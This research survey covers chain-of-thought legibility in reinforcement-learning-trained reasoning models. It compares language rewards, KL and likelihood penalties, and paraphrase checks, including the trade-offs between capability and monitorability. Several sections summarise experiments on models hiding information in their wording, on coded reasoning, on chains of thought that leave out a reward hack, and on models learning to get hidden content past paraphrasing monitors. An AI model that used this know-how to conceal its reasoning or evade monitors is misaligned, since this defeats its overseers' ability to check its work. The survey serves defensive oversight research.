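With the last design, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, so the policy cannot collect reward by writing nonsense in the right language. The strict check gives language much more weight, since a single foreign word can turn a positive reward into −1 if the detector flags it. Zhang and colleagues chose the strict check because they considered softer rewards too weak.

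M-Thinker's reward includes a second term that can raise the reward for a correct answer from 1 to as much as 2. Another language model compares the intermediate results in the policy's reasoning with those in the policy's own English solution to the same question, and the reward rises with the overlap. The term is meant to transfer skill from English to the other languages.

The smaller M-Thinker model started from a checkpoint that kept to the language of the question in only 6% of its responses to Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai questions. Prompting the checkpoint to use the question's language raised this to about 13%. After training, consistency was nearly 100%, and accuracy also improved. These gains cannot all be attributed to the language reward, because Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 correct solutions in the five languages. They cite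 a 2025 study by Park and colleagues in which a consistency reward prevented a drift towards the dominant language but greatly reduced accuracy.

### The August 2026 comparison

Dobler and colleagues provide the best evidence on the drawbacks of rewarding a model for reasoning in the reader's language. They trained nine models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on logic, arithmetic and similar puzzles in 11 languages. Each run lasted 500 steps and had no KL penalty. Some runs gave a bonus for reasoning in English, and others for reasoning in the language of the question.

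Both bonuses worked. When tested in the language they had trained on, the models rewarded for reasoning in English did so 91% of the time, and those rewarded for reasoning in the question's language did so 95% of the time. Reasoning in English was more accurate, but only by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. This gap is much smaller than the losses Qi and colleagues saw on hard questions, so lack of practice probably explains much of the accuracy lost when a model is forced to reason in a particular language.

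The advantage of English varied widely around the average and was much greater for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. For some training languages, including Spanish, Thai and Swahili, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters scored more than 10 points higher on easy mathematics with English reasoning. Training a larger Gemma model to reason in Bengali made it worse at easy mathematics, while the same training with English reasoning improved it.

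Dobler and colleagues ran each combination once, so the figures for individual models and languages are uncertain. They also compared two language rewards with each other, without a baseline that had no language reward. The 1.3 to 4.1 points are therefore the loss from using the reader's language instead of English, and cannot be used to estimate what DeepSeek-R1 lost by keeping to one language.

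### Why the cost is larger for some languages

A model trained on less Swahili than English will usually be worse at reasoning in Swahili. If it solves 60% of problems when it reasons in English, 55% in French and 20% in Swahili, requiring it to always reason in the reader's language lowers its accuracy by 5 points for French readers and 40 for Swahili readers before any further training.

RL then gets less signal about correctness in the weaker language. With eight attempts per question and a 20% success rate, all eight attempts fail about 17% of the time, and GRPO gets no signal about correctness from that question. At a 60% success rate, all eight fail less than 0.1% of the time. Dobler and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting puzzle difficulty to each model's performance.

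A reward can also make the target language more common only if the policy already uses it occasionally. Dobler and colleagues rewarded a non-English language only if the model already used it in at least 2.5% of its reasoning. At that rate, about 18% of groups of eight samples contain an example. The 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint behind M-Thinker answered Korean questions consistently in Korean only 0.25% of the time, so about 2% of groups would contain an example. This explains why Zhang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning.

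The model's internal processing may add to the difficulty. Wang and colleagues converted the activations in each layer of a 70-billion-parameter model into the tokens they most resembled. On Hindi puzzles, these tokens were mostly in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. If the model does much of its processing in a form closer to English, writing every step in Hindi requires an extra conversion that can introduce errors. However, the evidence is correlational, and a token in Latin script is not necessarily an English word.

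Too much pressure to use unfamiliar languages can make text less legible. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of answers per question from 5 to 10 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its final accuracy on MGSM was 15.2% instead of 51.0%, and it wrote a lot of garbled text. They blame too much exposure to languages the model knew poorly. But accuracy was 39.9% with 16 answers, so the amount of exposure cannot be the whole explanation.

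### What a language reward misses

A language detector identifies which language a text is in, but not whether the text makes sense. This table compares how a language-consistency reward and a likelihood score would probably treat several kinds of text from earlier sections when the target language is English.

| Text | Language-consistency reward | Likelihood under the pre-RL model |
|---|---|---|
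| Clear English with one Chinese term | Slightly reduced | Depends on how often that model mixes |
| Clipped notes such as "Need solve" | Full | Low mean |
| Strings such as "disclaim overshadow overshadow" | Full | Low at first, higher with repetition |
| An ordinary word with a private meaning | Full | Often high |
| A fluent account that leaves out a hack | Full | High |

DeepSeek's reward would therefore miss most of o3's odd passages, and so would a count of human-language tokens. A developer could see a consistency score of 100% while the reasoning became steadily harder to follow.

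Ignoring content has one advantage. This reward scores a plain English admission of cheating as highly as an honest-looking solution in English, so unlike a likelihood penalty, it gives the policy no direct incentive to hide a hack. In the framework of Kaufmann and colleagues, it is orthogonal to the task reward as long as the model can describe its work in the target language.

A likelihood penalty may do little to reduce language mixing. The base Qwen2.5-32B model switched languages in 14.8% of its answers to Chinese questions, so it would not assign a low probability to every switch. If it gave the English word "undefined" a probability of 10% in a Chinese sentence, the log-probability would be −2.3, far above a floor of −8. A distilled checkpoint might assign switches even higher probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages more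 than the models they started from. For the largest, average entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.23.

The two scores can even favour different languages. Before RL, the Qwen model that Wu and colleagues trained answered 90% of Bengali questions in English when it could choose the language. Scoring against that model would reward English reasoning on those questions, which would not help someone who reads only Bengali. A developer who needs the reasoning in Bengali would have to reward Bengali separately or instruct the pre-RL model to use it before scoring the text.

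## Paraphrase checks

A paraphrase check tests how the model uses its chain of thought, whereas a language reward and a likelihood score evaluate only the text. A second model rewords the reasoning while keeping its meaning, and the tester checks whether the first model still reaches the right answer. If the first model relies only on the plain meaning of the words, rewording should not change its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the model may have been using something else, such as a private meaning for a word or a detail of the phrasing.

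A developer can run this check on a finished model, or paraphrase the reasoning every time the model runs. The developer can also paraphrase the reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that the model never learns to rely on exact wording.

### How the test works

1. The policy answers a set of questions, and the tester records each chain of thought.
2. The tester cuts each chain of thought at some point, for example after the third sentence, and discards the rest.
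3. A second model rewords the part before the cut.
4. The policy continues from the reworded text and gives an answer.
5. The tester compares the accuracy with two baselines, the original reasoning and no reasoning at all.

The cut is necessary because most chains of thought state the answer near the end. If the paraphraser reworded the whole text, the policy could copy the answer from it.

The baseline without reasoning shows how much accuracy rewording could remove. If the policy scores 80% with its original reasoning, 70% with reworded reasoning and 40% with none, rewording has removed 10 of the 40 points that reasoning contributed. If the policy instead scored 78% without reasoning, the test could detect almost nothing, because a model that ignores its reasoning passes however that reasoning is worded. Korbak and colleagues add that tests like this do not distinguish between models that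 need to reason in writing and models that merely tend to.

### An early test on short reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains of thought per question. The paraphraser did not see the question, so the question could not lead it to steer the reasoning towards the correct answer.

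Accuracy with reworded reasoning closely matched accuracy with the original on almost all the tasks. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to hold information that explained the benefit of reasoning. The algebra result is the most informative because reasoning helped much more there, raising accuracy from 28% to 43%. On each of the other seven tasks, reasoning changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and on one of them it lowered accuracy.

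The model was also trained on human feedback rather than with RLVR, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences. Current reasoning models can write thousands of words after the cut, enough to redo the work in their own phrasing. To prevent this, a tester would have to reword each new passage before the model reads it.

### Training a model on reworded reasoning

Dividing reasoning into passages for rewording can itself lower accuracy. In exploratory work for Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger found that asking a model to divide its reasoning into blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics by 7%. A tester who didn't know this might blame the loss on hidden content.

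Roger therefore trained a model on reworded reasoning, so that it could adapt to the new style. An early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded them in a standard format. Roger then fine-tuned the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the reworded solutions and, separately, on the originals.

The two versions had very similar accuracy. Versions trained to answer with no reasoning, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly, so the reasoning contributed a lot and the test could have detected a drop in accuracy. The result was similar with weaker base models, although rewording the text in several chunks, which made the style less consistent, lowered performance.

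The paraphraser made mistakes. In one solution, the original model correctly found that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then double-checked it. The reworded version called the correct result wrong before checking it. Models trained on such text picked up the habit of writing "This is wrong". Accuracy barely changed despite these errors, which makes it less likely that the model depended on fine details of wording.

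Roger also deleted words at random from the training text. Deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more, but the drops were about the same for the reworded and original texts. If the original wording had contained a fragile code, accuracy should have dropped more for the original text. Roger considers this evidence ambiguous, partly because base models have trouble learning from badly damaged text.

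A small gap does not rule out hidden content, because rewording may remove only some of it. If rewording removed a fifth of the hidden content, a gap of 1 point could mean that all of it accounted for about 5 points. The experiment also covered only mathematics and an early checkpoint, so later training could have changed the result.

### Checking a model that reasons in code

Roger's experiment could not show whether a paraphrase check would catch a model that depended on the wording of its reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on three kinds of puzzle, with 5,000 examples of each. Another small model solved these puzzles less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. In the training examples, a fixed code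 replaced the numbers and main terms in the reasoning.

Instead of accuracy, they measured the probability that the model gave to its original answer, before and after GPT-4o-mini reworded the reasoning:

score = (log p_reworded − log p_original) / −(log p_reworded + log p_original)

A score of zero means rewording had no effect, and a score near −1 means it made the answer very unlikely. The score is more sensitive when the model is confident. A fall from 99% to 97% gives −0.50, while a fall from 50% to 30% gives only −0.27. Because the first fall would rarely change an answer, a developer should also look at the probabilities.

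The score distinguished the coded model from a control trained on ordinary reasoning. The difference was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, most visibly on a puzzle about the largest island in a grid, so a developer who tested only the final checkpoint might have missed it. The test was also easier than a real case, because the prompts gave the model the code, while a policy in reinforcement learning would have to invent one.

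Liu and colleagues combine rewording with two other changes to the reasoning. The table shows how they expect each change to affect the probability of the answer.

| Type of reasoning | Remove it | Reword it | Replace it with unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Written in a code | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Done silently while writing irrelevant text | Falls | Little change | Little change |
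| Written to justify an answer already chosen | Little change | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

A model that reasons silently will pass the paraphrase check, because rewording its irrelevant text doesn't change how useful that text is. Only the last column distinguishes it from a model that reasons normally.

### Rewording while the model runs

A developer can also use paraphrasing as a filter to remove any hidden content before the model can use it. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, first showed that hidden content could be useful. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to pass itself an intermediate result through its choice of wording in innocent-looking text. The model's answers then matched the user's political views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Random wording gave no such gain, so the benefit came from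 the hidden content, not the extra text.

To test the filter, they wrote programs that hid messages in a language model's answers and measured how much of each message survived rewording. They expected these programs to hide information better than a model would by itself. The paraphraser was GPT-3.5 Turbo, while most of the programs used the stronger GPT-4. This difference matters because a paraphraser that can read the hidden content might preserve it.

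Rewording nearly always left less than 2 bits of information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, 100 kilobytes of reasoning could hold about 300 bits, roughly as much as 38 typed characters. That is far too little for a detailed plan but might be enough for a few intermediate results.

The filter did little harm to the quality of reasoning on mathematics problems, but Roger and Greenblatt measured quality with a language model judge and did not count correct answers. On general instructions, rewording reduced the rate at which the judge preferred the answers by 8%. At 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 Turbo reword GPT-4's text added about 5% to the cost. It would have added 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

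Rewording the chain of thought only after it is complete can stop hidden content from reaching the answer, but the model has already read its own original wording while writing the later steps. Roger and Greenblatt therefore suggest rewording a long chain of thought at several points.

Models may need training to work with such interruptions. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that rewording can moderately reduce performance in models without this training. It also cites the system card for Anthropic's Mythos as evidence that current models can handle some kinds of rewording after additional training.

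### A paraphraser inside reinforcement learning

If the paraphraser is already present during reinforcement learning, the policy has less reason to develop private wording at all. In the simplest version, the policy writes a chain of thought, a frozen model rewords it, and the policy answers from the reworded text:

expected reward = sum over every CoT and rewording of P(CoT | question) × P(rewording | CoT) × P(correct answer | question, rewording)

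Two different chains of thought earn the same expected reward if they lead to the same rewordings. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains how this could limit drift. If the policy starts to write in a way the paraphraser cannot interpret, the rewording loses some of the meaning, the answers get worse and the reward falls.

A paraphrase check makes the text understandable to the paraphraser, which is not quite the same as making it legible to people. If the paraphraser can decode clipped notes or ignore stray symbols, the policy loses no reward for writing them. An overseer should therefore read the reworded text, which is the version the answer depends on. The paraphraser also does not lower the reward when the policy admits to a hack, so it avoids the conflict with the task reward that a likelihood penalty can create.

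Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, proposed a more elaborate version in 2024 that uses separate models for reasoning and answering. The reasoner reads the question and writes the chain of thought. A frozen paraphraser rewords it several ways, and the presenter writes the answer from the question and one of the rewordings. Training updates the reasoner and the presenter based on the quality of the answer.

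Separate weights are meant to reduce feedback spillover, in which a habit learned in the answers carries over to the reasoning. The paraphraser makes it harder for the two models to develop a private code, but the reasoner could still use one for itself unless the paraphraser also rewords the text as the reasoner writes it.

No one seems to have published a training run with all three parts. The two-model experiment in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* comes closest, but did not use the paraphraser. The researchers call its mixed results "some positive evidence" for the split.

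Enough training could also teach a policy to get hidden content past the paraphraser. The *Roadmap* cites a 2024 study by Mathew and colleagues in which two language models learned to do this when trained specifically for it. The *Roadmap* suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is deployed. If performance does not drop, the model probably does not depend on content hidden in its wording. If it does drop, the developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one.

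Caleb Biddulph has proposed a related method that needs no rewording. The policy starts the chain of thought, and at a random point a frozen model takes over and finishes the task. Training then updates only the last step the policy wrote before the handover. Unlike a likelihood penalty, which favors text the frozen model would have written, this method rewards text the frozen model can use to finish the task. As of October 2025, no one had implemented the method.

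### What rewording damages and what it leaves intact

A drop in accuracy can come from the paraphraser's mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to compare reworded reasoning with the originals, using 100 samples from each subject. GPT-5.1 rated the meaning as preserved in 98% of the science samples, 93% of the mathematics and 92% of the logic. If every logic sample whose meaning changed led to a wrong answer, accuracy would fall by up to 8 points even if the original reasoning had no hidden content.

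A drop can also occur because the policy is reading text it would not have written. In a pilot for *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), a model checked 335 wordier versions of its reasoning token by token and rejected the first token of every one. This happened even when the model had written the wordier text itself under a different prompt. Removing illegible text from QwQ's reasoning raised the same difficulty. Roger's approach of training on the reworded text reduces the problem but takes much more compute than a quick test.

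The paraphraser may also improve the reasoning by correcting an error or adding a missing step, which would hide the policy's dependence on its original wording. Hiding the question from the paraphraser makes this less likely. However, a paraphraser that sees the question can better drop irrelevant details, so Roger and Greenblatt tested that version too. They also had the paraphraser, GPT-3.5 Turbo, write new reasoning from scratch with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. This scored worse than its paraphrases of GPT-4's reasoning, so the paraphraser was passing on GPT-4's work and not just solving the problem again.

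A paraphraser has less to change in mathematics and code. It can replace "therefore" with "so", but it has to keep the numbers and equations. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that the prose in reasoning traces is largely redundant, while the numbers and the stated answer are essential. A model can pass a paraphrase check on mathematics mainly because the paraphraser left these essential parts unchanged. In code, a paraphraser may need to understand the whole program to know whether it can safely swap two function calls.

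Information carried by the choice of ideas is even harder to remove. If a model illustrates a point with a particular example, a faithful paraphraser keeps the example and anything that choice conveys. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports that content carried by ideas survived standard paraphrasing in four open-weight models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* says that even very strong paraphrasing cannot rule out hidden reasoning, but that training is unlikely to produce, by chance, a sophisticated second meaning for ordinary English.

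### Combining the check with a likelihood score

A likelihood score can barely detect a second meaning in fluent text. Suppose the pre-RL model gives each of two phrases a probability of 50%. The log-likelihood is the same whichever phrase the policy chooses, so the choice can convey one bit without affecting the score. A KL penalty does lower the reward of a policy that always picks the same phrase in that context. But at the weight of 0.02 that UK AISI used, the reduction would be only about 0.014 points, and a slightly higher chance of a correct answer could easily outweigh it. The *Roadmap* warns that a KL penalty might even encourage hidden content, because it discourages strange language but not new meanings within ordinary language.

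The next table shows how the two methods would probably treat different kinds of reasoning.

| Chain of thought | Likelihood under the pre-RL model | Accuracy after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish that the model ignores | Low at first | Unchanged |
| Gibberish that the model uses | Low at first | Falls, unless the paraphraser preserves what the model uses |
| Fluent text with a second meaning in its wording | High | Falls |
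| Fluent text with a second meaning in its ideas | High | Unchanged |
| Fluent text that leaves out a hack | High | Unchanged |

The likelihood score and the paraphrase check are more informative together. If a text has a low likelihood but still works after rewording, the strange parts are probably useless, and a penalty could remove them with little loss of accuracy. If it has a high likelihood but stops working after rewording, the developer should look for hidden content, after ruling out paraphrasing errors and unfamiliar style. Neither method detects the last two kinds of text.

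Scoring also takes less compute than a paraphrase check. It needs a single pass, whereas a paraphrase check on a 10,000-token chain of thought requires the second model to write up to 10,000 new tokens and the policy to continue from them. A developer could therefore score every chain of thought during training and run the paraphrase check on a few hundred questions at regular checkpoints. Checking throughout the run would also help catch a signal that fades, as it did in the coded Olmo model.

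## What the constraints cost in performance

Sullivan and Koller proved that limiting language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers must accept more drift to keep advancing the frontier. The proof is sound, but the result depends on how they measure drift and does not apply to a KL penalty or a likelihood penalty.

### A proof that limiting drift limits reward

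Sullivan and Koller measure drift over the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose a developer allows a policy to drift by at most some fixed amount. Their third theorem is that a larger allowance always exists under which the best policy earns more. The proof has three steps:

1. A policy that always gives the most likely correct answer earns the highest possible reward. Its drift is infinite, because people sometimes give other answers and this policy never does.
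2. The best policy within the allowance has finite drift, so it must be a different policy, and it earns less.
3. A blend of the two policies earns more than the best policy within the allowance, so the blend must lie outside it. The blend's drift is still finite, and that amount is the larger allowance.

The proof holds regardless of how the reasoning is worded, so the perfect policy has infinite drift even if its reasoning is exactly what people would write.

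For example, suppose people always reason correctly about a problem but write down the wrong answer 10% of the time. A policy copies their reasoning but learns to write down the wrong answer less often. The table gives the policy's drift by Sullivan and Koller's measure and its divergence in the direction that a KL penalty uses.

| Wrong answers | Expected reward | Drift, KL(human ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ human) |
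|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 1.056 | 0.105 |

Between the last two rows, the drift nearly triples while the reward rises by less than 0.001. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds another 0.23 to the drift, without limit, even though the reasoning never changes. A developer who capped drift at 1 would still allow a policy that makes an error only about twice in a million attempts. The theorem shows that a cap lowers the achievable reward, but the reduction can be tiny. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not established how steep the trade-off is, and that it probably depends on the task.

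They also anticipate the objection that all the drift could be in the answers. On a task that people find very hard, most human reasoning leads to a wrong answer. If a policy kept writing that reasoning but followed it with correct answers, they argue, the text would no longer mean what it did originally. This is a good point about such tasks, but it describes a loss of faithfulness, since people could still read the text. It does not apply to the example above, where the reasoning supported the correct answer all along.

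A policy can also improve by switching to correct reasoning that few people produce. Suppose 1% of people solve a problem with a clear proof and 99% make the same mistake. If a policy writes the proof 99.9% of the time and makes the mistake otherwise, its drift is about 6.8, even though a reader could follow everything it writes.

Sullivan and Koller have not tested the theorem, but plan to. They suggest it may explain why DeepSeek's language-consistency reward slightly lowered performance. However, they say it is unclear whether language mixing counts as drift by their definition, since bilingual people mix languages too.

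Other evidence suggests that the trade-off between oversight and capability varies. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* compared capability with monitorability across training checkpoints and found a weak, inconsistent relationship. For Qwen3-4B, more capable checkpoints tended to be less monitorable on mathematics but more monitorable on code. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the relationship was positive on mathematics but often negative on other subjects. Training this model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but considerably less capable. These results concern monitorability, so they do not test the theorem.

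### The cost of a KL or likelihood penalty is finite

A KL penalty averages over what the policy writes, so it barely penalizes a policy for leaving out other people's mistakes. In the last column of the table above, the divergence never exceeds 0.105, even for a policy that makes no mistakes.

The same reasoning gives the cost of perfect accuracy under a KL penalty towards the pre-RL model. Suppose that model solves a question with probability a. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the model's successful attempts in their original proportions and drops the failures. Each successful attempt becomes 1/a times as probable, so:

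KL(policy ‖ pre-RL model) = log(1/a) = −log a

The divergence is 1.61 if the pre-RL model succeeds 20% of the time, and 6.91 if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Allowing more divergence than that brings no further reward, so Sullivan and Koller's result does not hold in this direction.

The penalty's weight determines whether higher accuracy makes up for the penalty. The next table applies the scoring section's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to questions of different difficulty.

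| Pre-RL success rate | Best policy's accuracy, β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 100% | 99.98% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 2% | 0.01% |

At a weight of 0.02, which UK AISI used, or 0.001, which DeepSeek used, the penalty would barely reduce the best policy's performance. But training may not reach that policy, which has to produce only attempts that succeed. The penalty can still slow learning or discourage exploration, so any performance loss at these weights probably comes from the training process.

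With a likelihood penalty, a policy that always writes one correct chain of thought z incurs a penalty of λ times −log p0(z), where p0 is the model before reinforcement learning. This penalty is finite. Its smallest value for a correct solution is set by the correct reasoning that is most probable under p0, even if training first found something much stranger. If a garbled solution has a log-likelihood of −900 and a clear one −495, the policy can switch to the clear one and get a higher reward without losing accuracy.

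The penalty reduces accuracy when a wrong chain of thought is so much more probable than a correct one that it earns a higher total reward. Suppose a clear, correct solution has 1,500 tokens with a log-probability of −0.3 each and five surprising tokens at −9 each, while a familiar approach that fails has 400 tokens at −0.3 each. Their log-likelihoods are −495 and −120, a difference of 375. The correct solution earns more only if 375λ is less than 1, so λ must be below about 0.0027.

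Most of that difference comes from length. If the developer uses the mean instead, the scores are −0.33 and −0.30, and the correct solution wins at any λ below about 34. If the developer penalizes only the amount by which a token's score falls below a floor of −8, the correct solution loses five units and wins if λ is below 0.2. With a floor, the penalty is largest for solutions that the pre-RL model would consider improbable in any wording, and these may include some of the most valuable discoveries.

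### Replacing or dropping the reference model

Developers often loosen the tie to the original model when it restricts training. The DeepSeek-R1 recipe used a KL penalty weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the penalty tied it directly to the pre-RL model for only the first 400. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and replacing the reference model balances room for exploration against stability.

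According to the supplement, the developers put the KL term in the loss because they thought that subtracting it from the reward might stop responses from getting longer. PPO, an older algorithm, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, so the total penalty grows with the length of the response. A likelihood penalty summed over tokens has the same drawback.

A short calculation shows how replacing the reference weakens the constraint. If training reached the best policy in each period, that policy would be proportional to the previous reference times exp(R/β). After n periods:

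policy proportional to p0 · exp(nR/β)

This is the best policy under a KL penalty towards the original model with a weight of β/n, so a weight of 0.001 falls to about 0.00004 after 26 periods.

In this ideal case, equally successful texts would still keep their original proportions, because p0 remains in the formula. But real training stops well short of the optimum, and any chance change in wording during one period becomes part of the reference for the next. Suppose a strange word doubles in probability in each of ten periods. Its log-probability is never more than 0.69 above the current reference, but the word ends up 1,024 times as probable as at the start. Measured against a fixed reference, the increase in log-probability would be 6.93.

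*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared these approaches in training with a learned reward model. One run kept the original reference but reduced the weight to β/n in the nth period, which in theory leads to the same policy as replacing the reference. It did better than a run with a fixed weight but worse than one that replaced the reference. The paper attributes the advantage of replacement to the new reference keeping the policy near the good region it had already found. The developer of a model that reasons in clear English might want the same stability, but a recent reference preserves whatever style the policy has acquired, even if it is garbled.

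*DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL term. Its developers argue that a model learning to write long chains of thought can move far from its starting distribution, so the restriction is unnecessary. Their argument suggests that the penalty would hinder training, but it does not address whether people can still read the chains of thought. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the objective no longer refers to the base model.

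DAPO reports that overly long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which the standard GRPO loss failed to penalise properly because it gives each token in a long response less weight. The developers changed the loss so that every token counts equally. This raised accuracy by only one point, but they report that it made training more stable. The new loss still penalises gibberish only through the reward, so it would not discourage gibberish in responses that reach the correct answer.

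In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and kept a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001. They argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models, whereas their model could already write coherent reasoning. They found that the penalty kept the model's output varied and its training stable.

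Even at that weight, the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. The usual formula for estimating the divergence may contribute to this. For each token it computes r − log r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. If training has cut a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and the policy still samples it, r is 500 and the estimate is about 493, which can outweigh the combined estimates for hundreds of ordinary tokens.

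### What developers gained by loosening the constraint

Few of these reports isolate the effect of the KL penalty. DeepSeek's developers published no comparison with a fixed reference. DAPO raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 50%, but its breakdown attributes all 20 points to changes other than the one to the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* reports that its recipe improved mathematics by 14.7% and logic puzzles by 54.8%, but gives no separate figure for replacing the reference. In one case, a reset reversed a sharp drop in coding performance. However, each reset also cleared the optimiser's memory of earlier updates, and the team often changed the data, the reward or other settings at the same time.

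A small ablation does isolate the penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, used GRPO to train models to choose the best style of reasoning for each problem. They trained two of the models both with and without a KL penalty:

| Test | 1.5B, no penalty | 1.5B, penalty | 7B, no penalty | 7B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 58.3% | 54.2% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
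| AIME 2025 | 37.5% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| GPQA | 43.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% | 46.3% |
| Average | 46.3% | 43.9% | 47.1% | 45.2% |

The penalty lowered average accuracy by about 2 points. Accuracy was higher without it in all six comparisons, but these come from only two pairs of models. Each AIME result covers 30 problems with four attempts each, so the largest gap, 4.1 points, is five answers out of 120, and the smallest is one answer. The paper's discussion lists removing the penalty among the changes that reduced accuracy, which contradicts its table.

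NVIDIA had already put the smaller model through long reinforcement learning in *Scaling Up RL*, so the penalty kept it near that checkpoint rather than near a pre-RL model. Wang, Song and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show whether the penalty made the chain of thought any more legible in exchange for those 2 points.

UK AISI noted in June 2026 that most open frontier pipelines include a KL-style term. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that automatic checks make the term unnecessary and that it may restrict learning too much. Among closed developers, OpenAI has said that it applies no direct pressure on the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It could still use a KL penalty if it doesn't count one as direct pressure.

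### The cost of running the frozen model

Scoring also takes computing time. As a rule of thumb, one pass through a model takes about a third as much arithmetic as a training update on the same text. If generating responses takes 70% of a run's time and updates take 30%, scoring every response with a frozen copy of the same size would add roughly 10% to the run's time. The actual increase depends on the hardware and the length of the responses. Very long responses take more computation per token because each token attends to all the earlier ones, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses could reach 65,536 tokens late in training.

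DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, which it values at $202,000. That total includes the passes by the reference model, but DeepSeek gives no separate figure for them. If these passes added 10% to the rest of the run, they would account for about 9,000 hours, or $18,000.

Memory is a fairly small obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.34 terabytes, equal to the memory of 17 of the 512 GPUs in the run. DeepSeek's system also moves the reference model out of GPU memory after it has scored a batch, then loads it again for the next. In a run that uses LoRA, the original weights stay unchanged, so the system can score text with the starting model by switching off the added weights.

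A developer who keeps replacing the reference model would need a second frozen model, and a second pass, to measure drift from the original. To save time, they could score answers to only some of the questions. With GRPO, it would make sense to score either all the answers to a question or none, because the algorithm compares them with each other.

### What developers might pay for monitorability

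OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses a different method to estimate how much must be given up for better oversight. The company pre-trained a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models that performed equally well.

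Smaller models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor than larger models that reasoned briefly. A developer could therefore replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort and get more monitorable reasoning at about the same capability, though each response would take more computing power. Using that extra computing power for longer reasoning by the large model would give the developer a little more capability but less monitorability. OpenAI calls the capability given up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

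OpenAI describes the tax as small but does not give a single figure for it. It trained each model only once, which may be why the monitorability of its "medium" model does not fit the trend well. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tax could be different on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out the longer wait for an answer.

This tax produces a longer written record of the reasoning, which a penalty on wording does not. The same research offers some evidence on how much readable wording would help a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's summary, tracked average monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a clear dip midway through the Codex run. The changes mostly followed the length of the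 reasoning.

Some of o3's words changed meaning during its training, but this evidently did not cause a large overall loss of monitorability. Preventing those changes might have improved results on these tests only a little. However, the monitor was another OpenAI model, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it may share language patterns with the models it monitors. Ordinary wording might have helped a person, or a model from another company, more. OpenAI has since reported much lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so the stability of those two runs is not reliable evidence about newer models.

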